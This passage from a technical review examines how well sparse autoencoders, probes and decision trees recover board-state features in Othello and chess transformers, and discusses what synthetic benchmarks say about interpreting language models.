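Li and colleagues first used linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. These were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

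*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had performed poorly because of how the squares were labelled. Probes never exceeded 75% accuracy when squares were labelled black, white or empty, but reached 99.6% when they were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move.

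The rules are the same for both players, so encoding squares as "mine" or "yours" suits a model that predicts moves for both. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so a probe for "black" must also take into account whose turn it is. No single weighted sum can capture a relation that flips with the turn, but a linear probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that finds the empty squares and guesses the colours of the rest would be right about 73% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

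They also edited the encoded board, turning an opposing disc into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong moves and missed ones. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

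A model may not use the board state that a probe can read from it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the board is also linearly readable in a one-layer Othello model, but that editing it does not change the moves as expected. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer did respond to the edits. In the full OthelloGPT, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may partly rely on a shortcut, though edits to the board still worked there. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the probing to other language models.

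### Doubts about the answer key

The evidence is much weaker for models trained on games between experts. Li and colleagues trained one on roughly 110,000 championship games. It chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probes were wrong on 9.4% of board squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a test by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which a championship-trained model allowed a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The model trained on random games did not have this problem, but it also had well over a hundred times as much data, so the style of play may not be the cause. The random-game model is the safer choice for a dictionary test. The chess model also learned from human games, but it had far more of them than the championship Othello models did.

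The properties on the list may also be less separate than they look. With three possible states for each of 64 squares, the probes supply 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built all of them from shared parts. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each state, and a linear map that turns the activation into a small matrix $B$. The score for square $s$ being in state $c$ is

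$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c$$

This probe, with 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for states, was 99% accurate and used 58% as many parameters as the separate probes. $B$ holds 104 numbers, whereas 64 unrelated three-way choices would need 128. The directions that Lee and colleagues computed from the shared parts closely matched those of the independently trained probes. About 60% of each square vector's nearest neighbours belonged to squares that touch that square on the board, considerably more than in two control experiments.

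Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT stores the board in this form, but they ask whether some SAE latents might correspond to interactions between such components. If neighbouring squares have similar encodings, a latent that responds to a small area of the board could be a fair description of the model.

A model can also learn more than one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on pairs of Othello-like games, so the same moves could lead to two different boards. The models mostly used one shared encoding, and a probe trained on one game could be used to edit the board of the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. On openings legal in both games, probes read the ordinary Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. The model in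 effect represented the ordinary Othello board, so the variant's board would be the wrong ground truth for evaluating a dictionary on these openings.

### Huben's test of 180 properties

Huben trained his own OthelloGPT with the original architecture but on only 640,000 games. It chose illegal moves 5% of the time. His linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" misclassified 10% of squares, but nearly all of them had an AUROC above 0.9 when used to detect a single state. The only exceptions were the 12 probes for the four central squares, which are never empty. This left 180 properties for a dictionary to find.

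He trained an L1 autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the activations after layer 6, using the same weights for the encoder and decoder and no decoder bias. About 122 latents were active at a time, and the reconstruction did not explain 17% of the variance. For each property, he looked for a latent that detected it with an AUROC above 0.9.

Only nine properties had one, all of the form "this square is empty". These are easy to detect, because a square is empty exactly when it does not appear among the earlier moves. The best latent for a disc's owner had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner square. Corners are also easy, because a disc there can never change colour. Outside the corners, the best AUROC for an occupied square was 0.83.

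In ten runs with different random seeds, the autoencoders repeatedly found the corners and the ring of squares around the centre. Players can use the inner squares from the start of the game, so these squares change early and often in the autoencoder's training data. Many of the latents that appeared to detect legal moves were detecting empty squares, a large share of which are legal moves.

Other latents were interpretable but did not match anything on the list. One fired strongly when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly when the neighbouring line from E2 to E6 did. Huben concluded that a network's linear encoding and an autoencoder's latents can both be interpretable without being the same.

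### Objections and follow-ups

Readers suspected that the autoencoder was at fault, pointing to its tied weights and missing decoder bias. One thought it was badly undertrained and needed 10 to 100 times as much data. Huben trained new autoencoders with untied weights and on earlier layers, which raised the count from 9 to 33. Most of the gain came from changing the layer, since an autoencoder with tied weights found up to 30 at layer 3. When asked about the number of active latents, Huben replied that even a perfect dictionary of square states would have 64 active, one per square, plus others for whatever else the model represents.

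The game model was weak, but its errors don't explain the low count. Huben agreed that someone should repeat the test on the original OthelloGPT but was unsure whether the result would change. A group mentored by Nanda had already done so at layer 6, with several widths and penalties, and reported very similar results, though without giving counts. Another researcher working with the original model also found few single-square latents in the late layers, where latents tended to respond to combinations of nearby squares, and more in the middle layers.

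One reader suggested that the games were the cause. If lines of same-coloured discs are common, an autoencoder can lower its loss by using one latent for a whole line, as it did when it merged colours and shapes in the toy model. The F2 to F6 latent fits this explanation.

Another researcher reused Huben's code and game model at layer 3 to test other ways of enforcing sparsity. An ordinary L1 autoencoder found 29 properties, TopK found 34, and an autoencoder with no sparsity penalty found only one. A "leaky" TopK, which scales latents outside the top k down to small values instead of setting them to zero, found the most, at 45. That still leaves three quarters of the properties without a good detector. The researcher tried only a few settings for each method, so the ranking is tentative.

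### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues asked two questions of each dictionary. Does it have a single latent for each property, and can its latents together recover the position? Both scores treat a latent as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction $t$ of the highest value it reaches in the data:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ z_i(x) > t\, z_i^{\max}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

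Coverage answers the first question. It takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property $g$, then averages over the set $G$ of properties:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_{t}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Suppose that a white knight stands on f3 in 400 of 1,000 positions. Four latents each respond to a different arrangement of pieces that includes this knight. Each fires on 100 of those 400 positions and no others, and no two fire together. Each therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. If the best latents for two other properties have F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.5, coverage over the three properties is 0.6.

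Board reconstruction answers the second question. Karvonen and colleagues first label the latents on 1,000 games. A latent gets the label of every property that holds in at least 95% of the positions where it is on. It may have several labels or none. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever any latent with its label is on. If $P_t(x)$ is the predicted set of properties and $b(x)$ the true one, the score is

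$$\text{Reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \max_{t}\ F_1\big(P_t(x);\, b(x)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of test positions.

Take a position with four pieces to recover: white's knight on f3, pawn on e4 and rook on e1, and black's bishop on g4. Three latents are on:

| Latent | Labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | White knight on f3, white pawn on e4 |
| 2 | White pawn on e4, black bishop on g4, black queen on d7 |
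| 3 | None |

The prediction contains four pieces. Three are right, the queen is wrong and the rook is missing. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

A latent's labels depend on the activation threshold. For one chess latent, a white knight was on f3 in 98% of the positions where the latent fired at all, and a black bishop was on g4 in 79%. The bishop was there in 98% of the positions where the latent exceeded half its maximum activation, so the latent gets both labels at that higher threshold.

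Neither score includes empty squares, and the chess scores also leave out pieces that have not moved from their starting squares. With those pieces excluded, an autoencoder on the first layer, where the chess model has barely begun to compute the position, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. When Karvonen and colleagues counted unmoved pieces, the score rose to 0.52, because most of an early position can be guessed from how far the game has gone.

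### Scores on the two games

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders for each game on activations after layer 6, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents and 300 million tokens of training data. They used only positions with White to move, so that "mine" always meant white. These are the best scores on the piece-on-square properties:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
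|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, game model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained game model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(A more detailed table in the same paper gives 0.41 and 0.67 for the chess autoencoders, without explaining the difference.)

The scores for random weights measure how much a dictionary can get from the move text without any learned representation of the board. These scores are very low for reconstruction, so the high scores on the trained models reflect what those models learned. The probes, which were trained with labels, recovered the board almost perfectly, so the autoencoders missed some linearly available information. Karvonen later tested neurons as another baseline by applying both scores directly to the game models' MLP activations, without an autoencoder. The neurons did surprisingly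 well on Othello, though worse than the autoencoders.

The Othello coverage scores are probably too low. Cao and colleagues, who used the same evaluation code, point out that it scores only the 128 states for occupied squares but divides by all 192 square states, so coverage can't exceed 0.667. The probes' 0.99 is above that ceiling, so it must come from a different calculation. If the 2024 scores have the same flaw, the average F1 over the scored properties was about 0.78 for the trained model and 0.41 for the random one. A latent that is always on would have an F1 of roughly 0.42, because a given square holds one of the mover's discs about a quarter of the time, so the random model's score may not reflect any detection.

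Scores on the strategic chess properties varied widely:

| Property | Probe F1 | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
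| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

En passant is the most convincing success. It is a rare pawn capture that is legal for one move only, yet an autoencoder trained without labels had a latent for it. The perfect score for check is less impressive, since chess notation marks check with a plus sign. The coverage of 0.54 for "can give check" is almost meaningless, because the random model reached 0.52. Even the probes did poorly on pins and forks, so the dictionary's poor results there may be partly because the chess model doesn't encode them linearly.

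Both scores were highest for autoencoders that balanced sparsity and reconstruction well, which supports the usual way of choosing them. The scores also separated autoencoders that the usual measures rated the same. At the same L0, the game model predicted moves equally well from the reconstructions of autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents, but the wider ones had better coverage and board reconstruction.

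### p-annealing

The same paper introduced a training method called p-annealing. It replaces the L1 penalty with

$$\lambda_s \sum_i z_i^{\,p_s}$$

where $s$ is the training step. The exponent $p_s$ starts at 1, which gives the ordinary L1 penalty, and after 10,000 steps falls gradually to 0.2. As the exponent approaches zero, the penalty comes closer to counting the active latents instead of adding up their activations.

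With an exponent of 1, the penalty on a latent at strength 4 is 16 times the penalty on one at strength 0.25. With an exponent of 0.2, the penalties are 1.32 and 0.76, a ratio of only 1.7. Shrinking a strong activation then reduces the penalty only a little, while switching off a weak one reduces it substantially. Training that started at 0.2 would easily get stuck in a poor solution, so the method starts with a higher exponent and lowers it during training. This also changes the size of the penalty, so the method keeps adjusting $\lambda_s$ based on recent activations to avoid sudden jumps.

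Autoencoders trained this way consistently had better coverage than those with a constant L1 penalty, and shrank their activations less. They performed about as well as Gated autoencoders, which need 50% more computation per pass.

P-annealing should not discourage merged latents. In the absorption example, merging the two latents reduces the penalty by 29% under L1 and by 46% with an exponent of 0.2. Coverage still improved, so the benefits of p-annealing must have outweighed this effect.

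### How both results can be true

Huben asked whether any single latent could detect a property, whereas board reconstruction can combine many latents. The four knight latents above show that these tests can give very different results. Each latent misses three quarters of the knights on f3, so its AUROC is only 0.625 and it would clearly fail Huben's test. Together, the four detect every knight on f3 with no false positives.

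Coverage, which is closer to Huben's measure, was much lower than reconstruction on Othello. Karvonen and colleagues give the same explanation for the gap in chess, where many latents detect configurations such as a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. A high reconstruction score therefore shows that the latents' labels contain the position, but not that the dictionary has separated it into squares, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

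The experiments differed in other ways too:

- Huben's nine successes were all empty squares, which Karvonen and colleagues did not score.
- His autoencoder had 1,024 latents, and theirs had four or eight times as many.
- He trained on about 21 million activations, counting repeats, and they used 300 million.
- They reported the best of several hundred autoencoders.
- Their game model was far more accurate.

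These differences probably account for part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much. One could find out by counting the properties with an AUROC above 0.9 in the later autoencoders.

### Comparing layers

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applies autoencoders and probes to every layer of an Othello model. Du and colleagues trained autoencoders with ten random seeds, selected up to 50 of the best latents with an AUROC above 0.7 from each, and mapped the squares that these latents detected. Corners and edges stood out in the first layer. Central squares, whose discs change colour often, became more prominent in layers 2 and 4. Probe accuracy rose with depth.

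They conclude that autoencoders give a clearer and more robust picture than probes, but their evidence is only visual. The map for the probes counts neurons whose weights resemble a probe direction, while the map for the autoencoders counts latents that classify squares well, so the two maps use different measures. The AUROC threshold of 0.7 is also low, well below Huben's.

Du and colleagues also looked for latents that track whether a disc is stable, meaning that it can't change colour for the rest of the game. Earlier tests had not covered this property. Matching latents were most common in layers 2 to 4, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But the highest scores were for corners, where every disc is stable, so a latent that only detects an occupied corner would do just as well. The labels are also unreliable, because they count any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever the colours.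 For example, a black disc next to a white corner can still change colour if White plays on its other side. Du and colleagues suspect that these latents respond to simpler patterns of corners and edges, partly because the results varied between two seeds.

### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help detect a broken rule. They took real games and replaced one move with an illegal one, leaving the other moves unchanged. The illegal move was on an occupied square, trapped no discs, or would have been legal only for the other player. For comparison, they made copies of the same games in which they replaced that move with a different legal one.

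Their detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the layer-5 activation travels from one move to the next, $d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert$. It compares this distance with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for the same point in legal games, and reverses the sign so that a short step gives a high value:

$$g_t = -\frac{d_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The score for move $t$ is the average of $g$ over the four steps starting at that move, minus the average over the four steps before it, multiplied by a constant. An illegal move tends to be followed by unusually short steps, which raise the score.

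On raw activations, the detector had an AUROC of 0.68. It worked best for moves that trapped nothing (0.76) and was weak for moves on occupied squares (0.60). A supervised probe that separated legal from illegal moves reached 0.94, so the activations contain much more information about legality than the length of a step captures.

Cao and colleagues then measured the steps in the latents of eight kinds of autoencoder, each with 8,192 latents. Several did better than the raw activations, and the Gated autoencoder did best, at about 0.75. The gain is modest, and the same 500 games were used to score the autoencoders and to pick the best one. The gain is also weak evidence of recovery, because the step length combines all the latents. A dictionary might help just by giving more weight to useful directions, even if no single latent matched a rule or a square. Rescaling the raw activations in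 various ways would test this.

To compare the designs fairly, Cao and colleagues chose autoencoders with similar L0 values, between 184 and 260. These values are high for activations with 512 dimensions. Five of the autoencoders came from Karvonen's collection and three were new, and the two groups scaled their inputs differently.

An appendix reports how well the same autoencoders decode the board. Their reconstruction F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.94 despite similar L0 values, so L0 alone poorly predicts how much of the position a dictionary's labels recover. The linear probe at this layer classified 99.4% of squares correctly.

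The appendix also describes two problems with the data. The public collection of Othello games that Cao and colleagues used for their probes and evaluations is sorted and cut off at a fixed size. As a result, one of the four opening moves begins only 11% of the games instead of 25%, and drawing games with a new random seed mostly samples the same small part of the collection. The move lists also do not mark passes, which happen when a player has no legal move. Counting moves to work out whose turn it is will therefore sometimes swap "mine" and "yours", so the labels should come from replaying each game.

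## Judging latents that match no known feature

In a chess or Othello model, a latent that matches nothing on the researchers' list of properties could be one of four things:

- noise, meaning a direction that the dictionary happened to settle on in one training run
- a mixture of unrelated features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed can result from an L0 that is too low
- a combination of listed properties, such as a pawn on one square and a knight on another
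- a real feature that nobody put on the list.

The usual scores don't distinguish between these. Coverage uses only the best latent for each property, so adding a thousand junk latents would not lower it. The share of latents that match some property penalizes every unmatched latent equally. Of the 1,024 latents in Huben's Othello autoencoder, 844 (82%) would count as failures even if each of his 180 properties had its own perfect latent.

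### The dispute over the Othello categories

Huben's finding that only 9 of the 180 properties had a good detector led to a debate about what an autoencoder should find. Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, replied that "you don't get to pick the ontology". He argued that a probe can read many facts that the model may not use as basic units, so there is no reason to expect a latent for each. He also argued that a sparsity penalty favours latents for "A and B" and "A and not B" over a latent for A, even if the model represents A.

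If the model doesn't use single squares as units, the list of known features is wrong and the dictionary may be right. But if the sparsity penalty merges squares that the model represents separately, the dictionary is wrong.

The evidence on which units the model uses is mixed. Edits by Nanda and colleagues show that the model uses information about single squares. But Lee and colleagues note that squares and colours are distinct concepts in Othello, so "c4 is mine" may not be a basic unit either.

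The sparsity argument is sound, since the same incentive merged colours and shapes in the toy model, and merging reduces the penalty more as the number of squares grows. If each square's state has its own perpendicular direction at strength 1, the L1 penalty for Huben's line from F2 to F6 is 5 with separate latents and 2.24 with one latent for the whole line. However, five squares have only 15 single-square states but 243 possible arrangements, so a dictionary has room only for the most common arrangements.

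Karvonen and colleagues reported a board reconstruction score of 0.95, which supports Bloom's earlier prediction that combinations of latents would classify the board well. But the corrected coverage of about 0.78 means that many squares also had a fairly good latent of their own, so the penalty had not merged everything. Cao and colleagues add that coverage weights every property equally, while reconstruction pools all the squares. The gap between the two scores is therefore a poor measure of how often latents stand for combinations.

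Huben answered that missing the human-readable categories was exactly what worried him. An autoencoder might find latents that people can read but miss categories in the model that people would also understand. He was thinking of researchers trying to interpret a much more capable AI. His autoencoder was weak, and he offered the result as a single example, but the high reconstruction score does not remove the worry. Karvonen and colleagues labeled their latents using the true positions, which someone who did not already know about the squares could not have done.

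### Widening the list

The simplest response to an unmatched latent is to add properties to the list. Karvonen and colleagues' chess list includes 140 strategic properties, 128 of which concern squares the opponent threatens or the player can move to. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 93 labelled concepts to choose autoencoders for the chess model Maia-2, including open files, possible captures on key squares and 64 piece locations.

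Adding a single property to the list of known features can change how a latent is judged. Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that fired for a knight on e2 when it was Black's turn and for a knight on e7 when it was White's. They suggest that it detects an opposing knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank. With that property on the list, the latent would match a single feature instead of looking like a mixture of two unrelated facts.

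Longer lists also produce more lucky matches, so testers should score any new match on games they did not use to find it.

### Searching for conjunctions

Suppose that in 1,000 Othello positions, c4 is "mine" in 400, d4 is "theirs" in 500, and both hold in 240. A latent fires on 250 positions. Both properties hold in 228 of these, only the first in 12, only the second in 6, and neither in 4. Treating the latent as simply on or off gives these scores:

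| Scored against | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c4 mine | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| d4 theirs | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| c4 mine and d4 theirs | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The latent fails Huben's AUROC threshold of 0.9 for each square alone but passes it for the conjunction. Board reconstruction requires a precision of 0.95, so the latent would get the label "c4 mine" but narrowly miss "d4 theirs".

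Eight-by-eight Othello has 18,144 conjunctions of two square states and over 1.1 million of three. With so many candidates, some will fit a rare latent by luck. To guard against this, a tester can use separate games for the search and the scoring, and can also repeat the search after shuffling the latent's firings across positions to measure how good a fit chance alone produces.

A good match does not show whether the combination comes from the model or from the sparsity penalty. The model might well use this combination, because if e4 is also "theirs" and f4 is empty, a disc on f4 traps both d4 and e4. The model's neurons can help answer the question because no dictionary penalty shaped them. If some neurons respond to the same combination, the model probably computes it.

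### Fitting a decision tree to each latent

A decision tree predicts whether a latent fires by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the position, with each result determining the next test. Every path that ends in "fires" is a conjunction of test results. The tree can therefore find longer combinations without trying them all, and it can express alternatives, such as "A and B, or C".

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted decision trees to the model's MLP neurons, using as inputs the state of each square, the last move and the discs it turned over. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They also did better than sparse linear regression and an established rule-learning program. But each path was limited to four tests, which is too few for some moves. Trapping three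 discs in a line, for example, depends on five squares: an empty one, three of the opponent's and one of the player's own.

Zhang's UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), applied decision trees to dictionary latents. The Othello model has six layers and 128 dimensions and plays on a 6-by-6 board. Of its top n predictions, where n is the number of legal moves in the position, 99.62% were legal. For each layer, Zhang trained a JumpReLU autoencoder on the residual stream and a JumpReLU transcoder to replace the MLP, each with 8,192 latents. The trees used about 700 properties, including the owner of each square, recent moves, the directions in which discs flipped and the stage of the game. They had a maximum depth of ten.

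| Layer | Autoencoder latents with a tree | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Transcoder latents with a tree | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 617 | 35.8% | 50% | 258 | 58.1% | 85% |
| Second | 714 | 28.2% | 61% | 444 | 16.7% | 76% |
| Third | 663 | 20.7% | 64% | 647 | 10.4% | 68% |
| Fourth | 351 | 15.4% | 64% | 896 | 4.9% | 49% |
| Fifth | 460 | 10.2% | 59% | 542 | 4.1% | 58% |
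| Last | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43% | 2,938 | 1.8% | 71% |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later layers hold complex combinations. The share of latents with an F1 above 0.99 falls steadily from early to later layers in both the autoencoders and the transcoders. But at a threshold of 0.90, the autoencoders show no steady decline, and the last layer's transcoder has a higher share than the three before it.

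Many of the early rules are very simple. One first-layer latent fires until somebody plays on square 8, so it effectively detects that the square is empty. Huben's nine successes were of the same kind.

The share of near-perfect latents also depends on which latents are counted. Latents with fewer than three examples of firing or of not firing got no tree, which excluded 285 of the 543 latents that ever fired in the first transcoder. Its near-perfect latents make up 28% of all 543, compared with 35% for the first autoencoder counted the same way. The last autoencoder has more near-perfect latents than the first (280 against 221), but they make up a smaller share because it has many more latents overall. About 256 of its latents fire at a time, twice the number of dimensions, so it is hardly sparse.

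The sampling may also have raised the scores, because Zhang collected about as many positions where a latent fires as where it doesn't. Suppose a latent fires on 3% of positions, roughly the average for the fifth autoencoder, and a rule holds on all of these positions and on 1% of the others. The rule's F1 is 0.995 on a balanced sample and 0.86 on ordinary games.

A description with a high F1 can still be hard to read. In the fifth layer, 74% of the well-explained transcoder latents needed trees with five to ten levels, and a ten-level tree can have 1,024 leaves.

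### What explains the other latents

To find out why some trees failed, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees. The forest succeeded where the single tree failed for 7.7% of autoencoder latents and 13.3% of transcoder latents, so those latents follow rules too complex for one tree. Both methods failed for another 20.0% and 13.1%. (By this analysis, 70.3% of autoencoder latents had a good tree, whereas the table implies about 50%. The thesis does not explain the difference.)

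When both methods failed on a latent, Zhang attributes the failure to missing properties. That is plausible for some of these latents, but both methods would also fail on a latent that fires at random. Success is ambiguous too, because a tree can describe a mixture of two unrelated patterns as accurately as a single feature.

According to the thesis, poor training can't be the reason, because the model still predicted legal moves at least 99.3% of the time with any of the dictionaries in place. But Zhang trained the dictionaries only to preserve the model's predictions while using few latents, not to reconstruct the activations. Very different sets of latents could meet that goal, and some of those latents could be artifacts of the training. One transcoder latent had 29 duplicates.

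Zhang also argues that latents scored better than Singh's neurons because sparse dictionaries separate features that neurons mix. This may be right, but Zhang used deeper trees, more than twice as many candidate properties, a smaller board, and a different score. Fitting the same trees to the neurons of the 6-by-6 model would be a fairer comparison.

### Probing several latents together

Bloom suggested testing his prediction with sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only a few latents. The tester picks the one, two, four or eight latents that best predict a property and measures how quickly accuracy rises as the number of latents grows.

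In the worked example, a second latent might fire exactly when c4 and d4 are both "mine". Because d4 is one of the four central squares, it is never empty, so the two latents together cover every case of "c4 mine". Predicting "c4 mine" whenever either latent fires has an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the first latent alone, so the property is present in the dictionary but split across two latents.

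A probe on the whole dictionary would prove little, as when decoding a position on a circle. Probes on the same number of neurons as latents provide a baseline. This test can show that an unmatched latent carries known information, but it gives little evidence about latents that no probe selects.

### Checking other training runs

If a latent is noise, it should not reappear when training starts from different random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two runs with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. But many unshared latents in a smaller model were easy to interpret, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

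Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, and removing four of them harmed reconstruction and prediction less than removing one stable latent.

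Their synthetic test shows why an unstable latent isn't always noise. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, which is about how often a single random direction in that plane would match a given latent. Latents from different runs spanned the same plane but pointed in different directions within it, so a tester should also check whether groups of unstable latents span the same subspace across runs.

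If a latent reappears across training runs, that is good evidence that it isn't noise but only weak evidence that it isn't a mixture of features. On synthetic data, Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs tracks recovery of the true features, especially when the dictionary has the right number of latents. But if a merged latent lowers the loss, as in absorption, training favors it in every run.

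### Changing a latent and watching the moves

Board games allow precise predictions about interventions, because the rules determine which moves should become legal. Zhang ran six experiments, all in the same 32-move game. In one, Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer transcoder latents, "the move is 32" and "the move is 18". The probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

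Changing the model's representation of the board was harder. Zhang switched off nine transcoder latents in the fifth layer that detected an opposing disc on square 8. The probability of the move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, and switching off an unrelated latent had no such effect. But the probability of the moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, so the disc still partly influenced the model's predictions. A similar edit with ten autoencoder latents for another square raised the probability of the newly legal moves from 20.0% to 34.1%.

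The square-8 edit had almost no effect in the third and fourth layers. Other latents or later layers may have supplied the missing information, so a latent without a visible effect is not necessarily noise.

Singh and colleagues used a stricter control on neurons. For each square, they switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move there legal. The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made it legal and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did, so the neurons' effect was only partly specific to the pattern.

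For an unmatched latent, a tester can reverse the procedure by changing the latent first, then looking for a rule that explains which moves are affected. Zhang's interventions covered only latents that already had a rule, but a pruning test offers a starting point. The last transcoder needed 800 of its 3,151 latents to keep the model's accuracy at about 99.5%, and 494 of those 800 had a tree with an F1 above 0.90. Removing only the other 306 would show whether the model depends on them and, if so, for which moves.

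## Judging what the results say about language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test because a design that fails on features that are linear by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues make the same argument about the failures on their own data, writing that a more realistic setting would only be harder.

### Whether synthetic data sets a lower bar

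The argument works only if synthetic data is easier than real activations in every way that matters, not just in being linear. Korznikov and colleagues use synthetic data with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so about 440 equally strong features would have to be active at once to produce the same crosstalk. The dictionaries they trained on that model use 80 to 320 latents at a time. SynthSAEBench has less crosstalk, equivalent to about 100 active features in Gemma-2-2b. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that its directions overlap more than random directions would in a model with 6,000 dimensions, even if there were ten trillion of them.

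Failure on one synthetic dataset doesn't even predict failure on another. BatchTopK failed on Korznikov's equal-frequency data but did well on the Linear Representation Bench. JumpReLU failed on that benchmark, although the two designs performed similarly on SynthSAEBench. Training settings may explain part of these differences. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed JumpReLU's starting threshold and two other settings to suit their data, and without those changes the design might have looked like a failure.

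A failure is better evidence about language models when the experimenter knows its cause. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one feature fires only when another does, so we should expect it in a language model with such features, however many dimensions the model has. A recovery rate of 9% with no known cause gives much less reason to expect failures elsewhere.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is in the autoencoders and their training, not in the assumption of linear features. Their results show that current autoencoders would fall short even if that assumption were true. But the assumption could still be false for language models, which would be a second problem for the autoencoders.

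Passing a synthetic test is even weaker evidence. It shows that the code works and that training can find features with those particular statistics. In 2022, an L1 autoencoder recovered nearly all the features planted in toy data, but the same researchers' plots for a small language model looked quite different from those for the toy data.

### Five patterns from language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main evidence that their results transfer is that SynthSAEBench reproduces five patterns already seen in dictionaries for language models. Since researchers knew all five beforehand, none was a prediction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, in *SAEBench*, for example, had reported that Matryoshka autoencoders separate features best on language models despite doing slightly worse on the older proxy scores. Several of the patterns could also result from how the researchers set up the benchmark:

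| Pattern | What could produce it |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka has the best latents but poor reconstruction | Its first three groups end at 128, 512 and 2,048 latents, and the trees have 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren |
| Matching Pursuit reconstructs best but has poor latents | Nothing obvious, though the effect may need a narrow dictionary |
| Supervised probes beat autoencoders | The probes get perfect labels for features that are linear by construction |
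| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | Simple counting, on almost any data |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well | The researchers tuned JumpReLU to this data |

The Matryoshka result would be more convincing if it also appeared on data without a hierarchy, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test. The effect of dictionary size is also a problem. On language models, Matryoshka's lead grew with the size of the dictionary, whereas the wider dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on SynthSAEBench put Matryoshka last. (They used different group sizes, so this is not a clean contradiction.)

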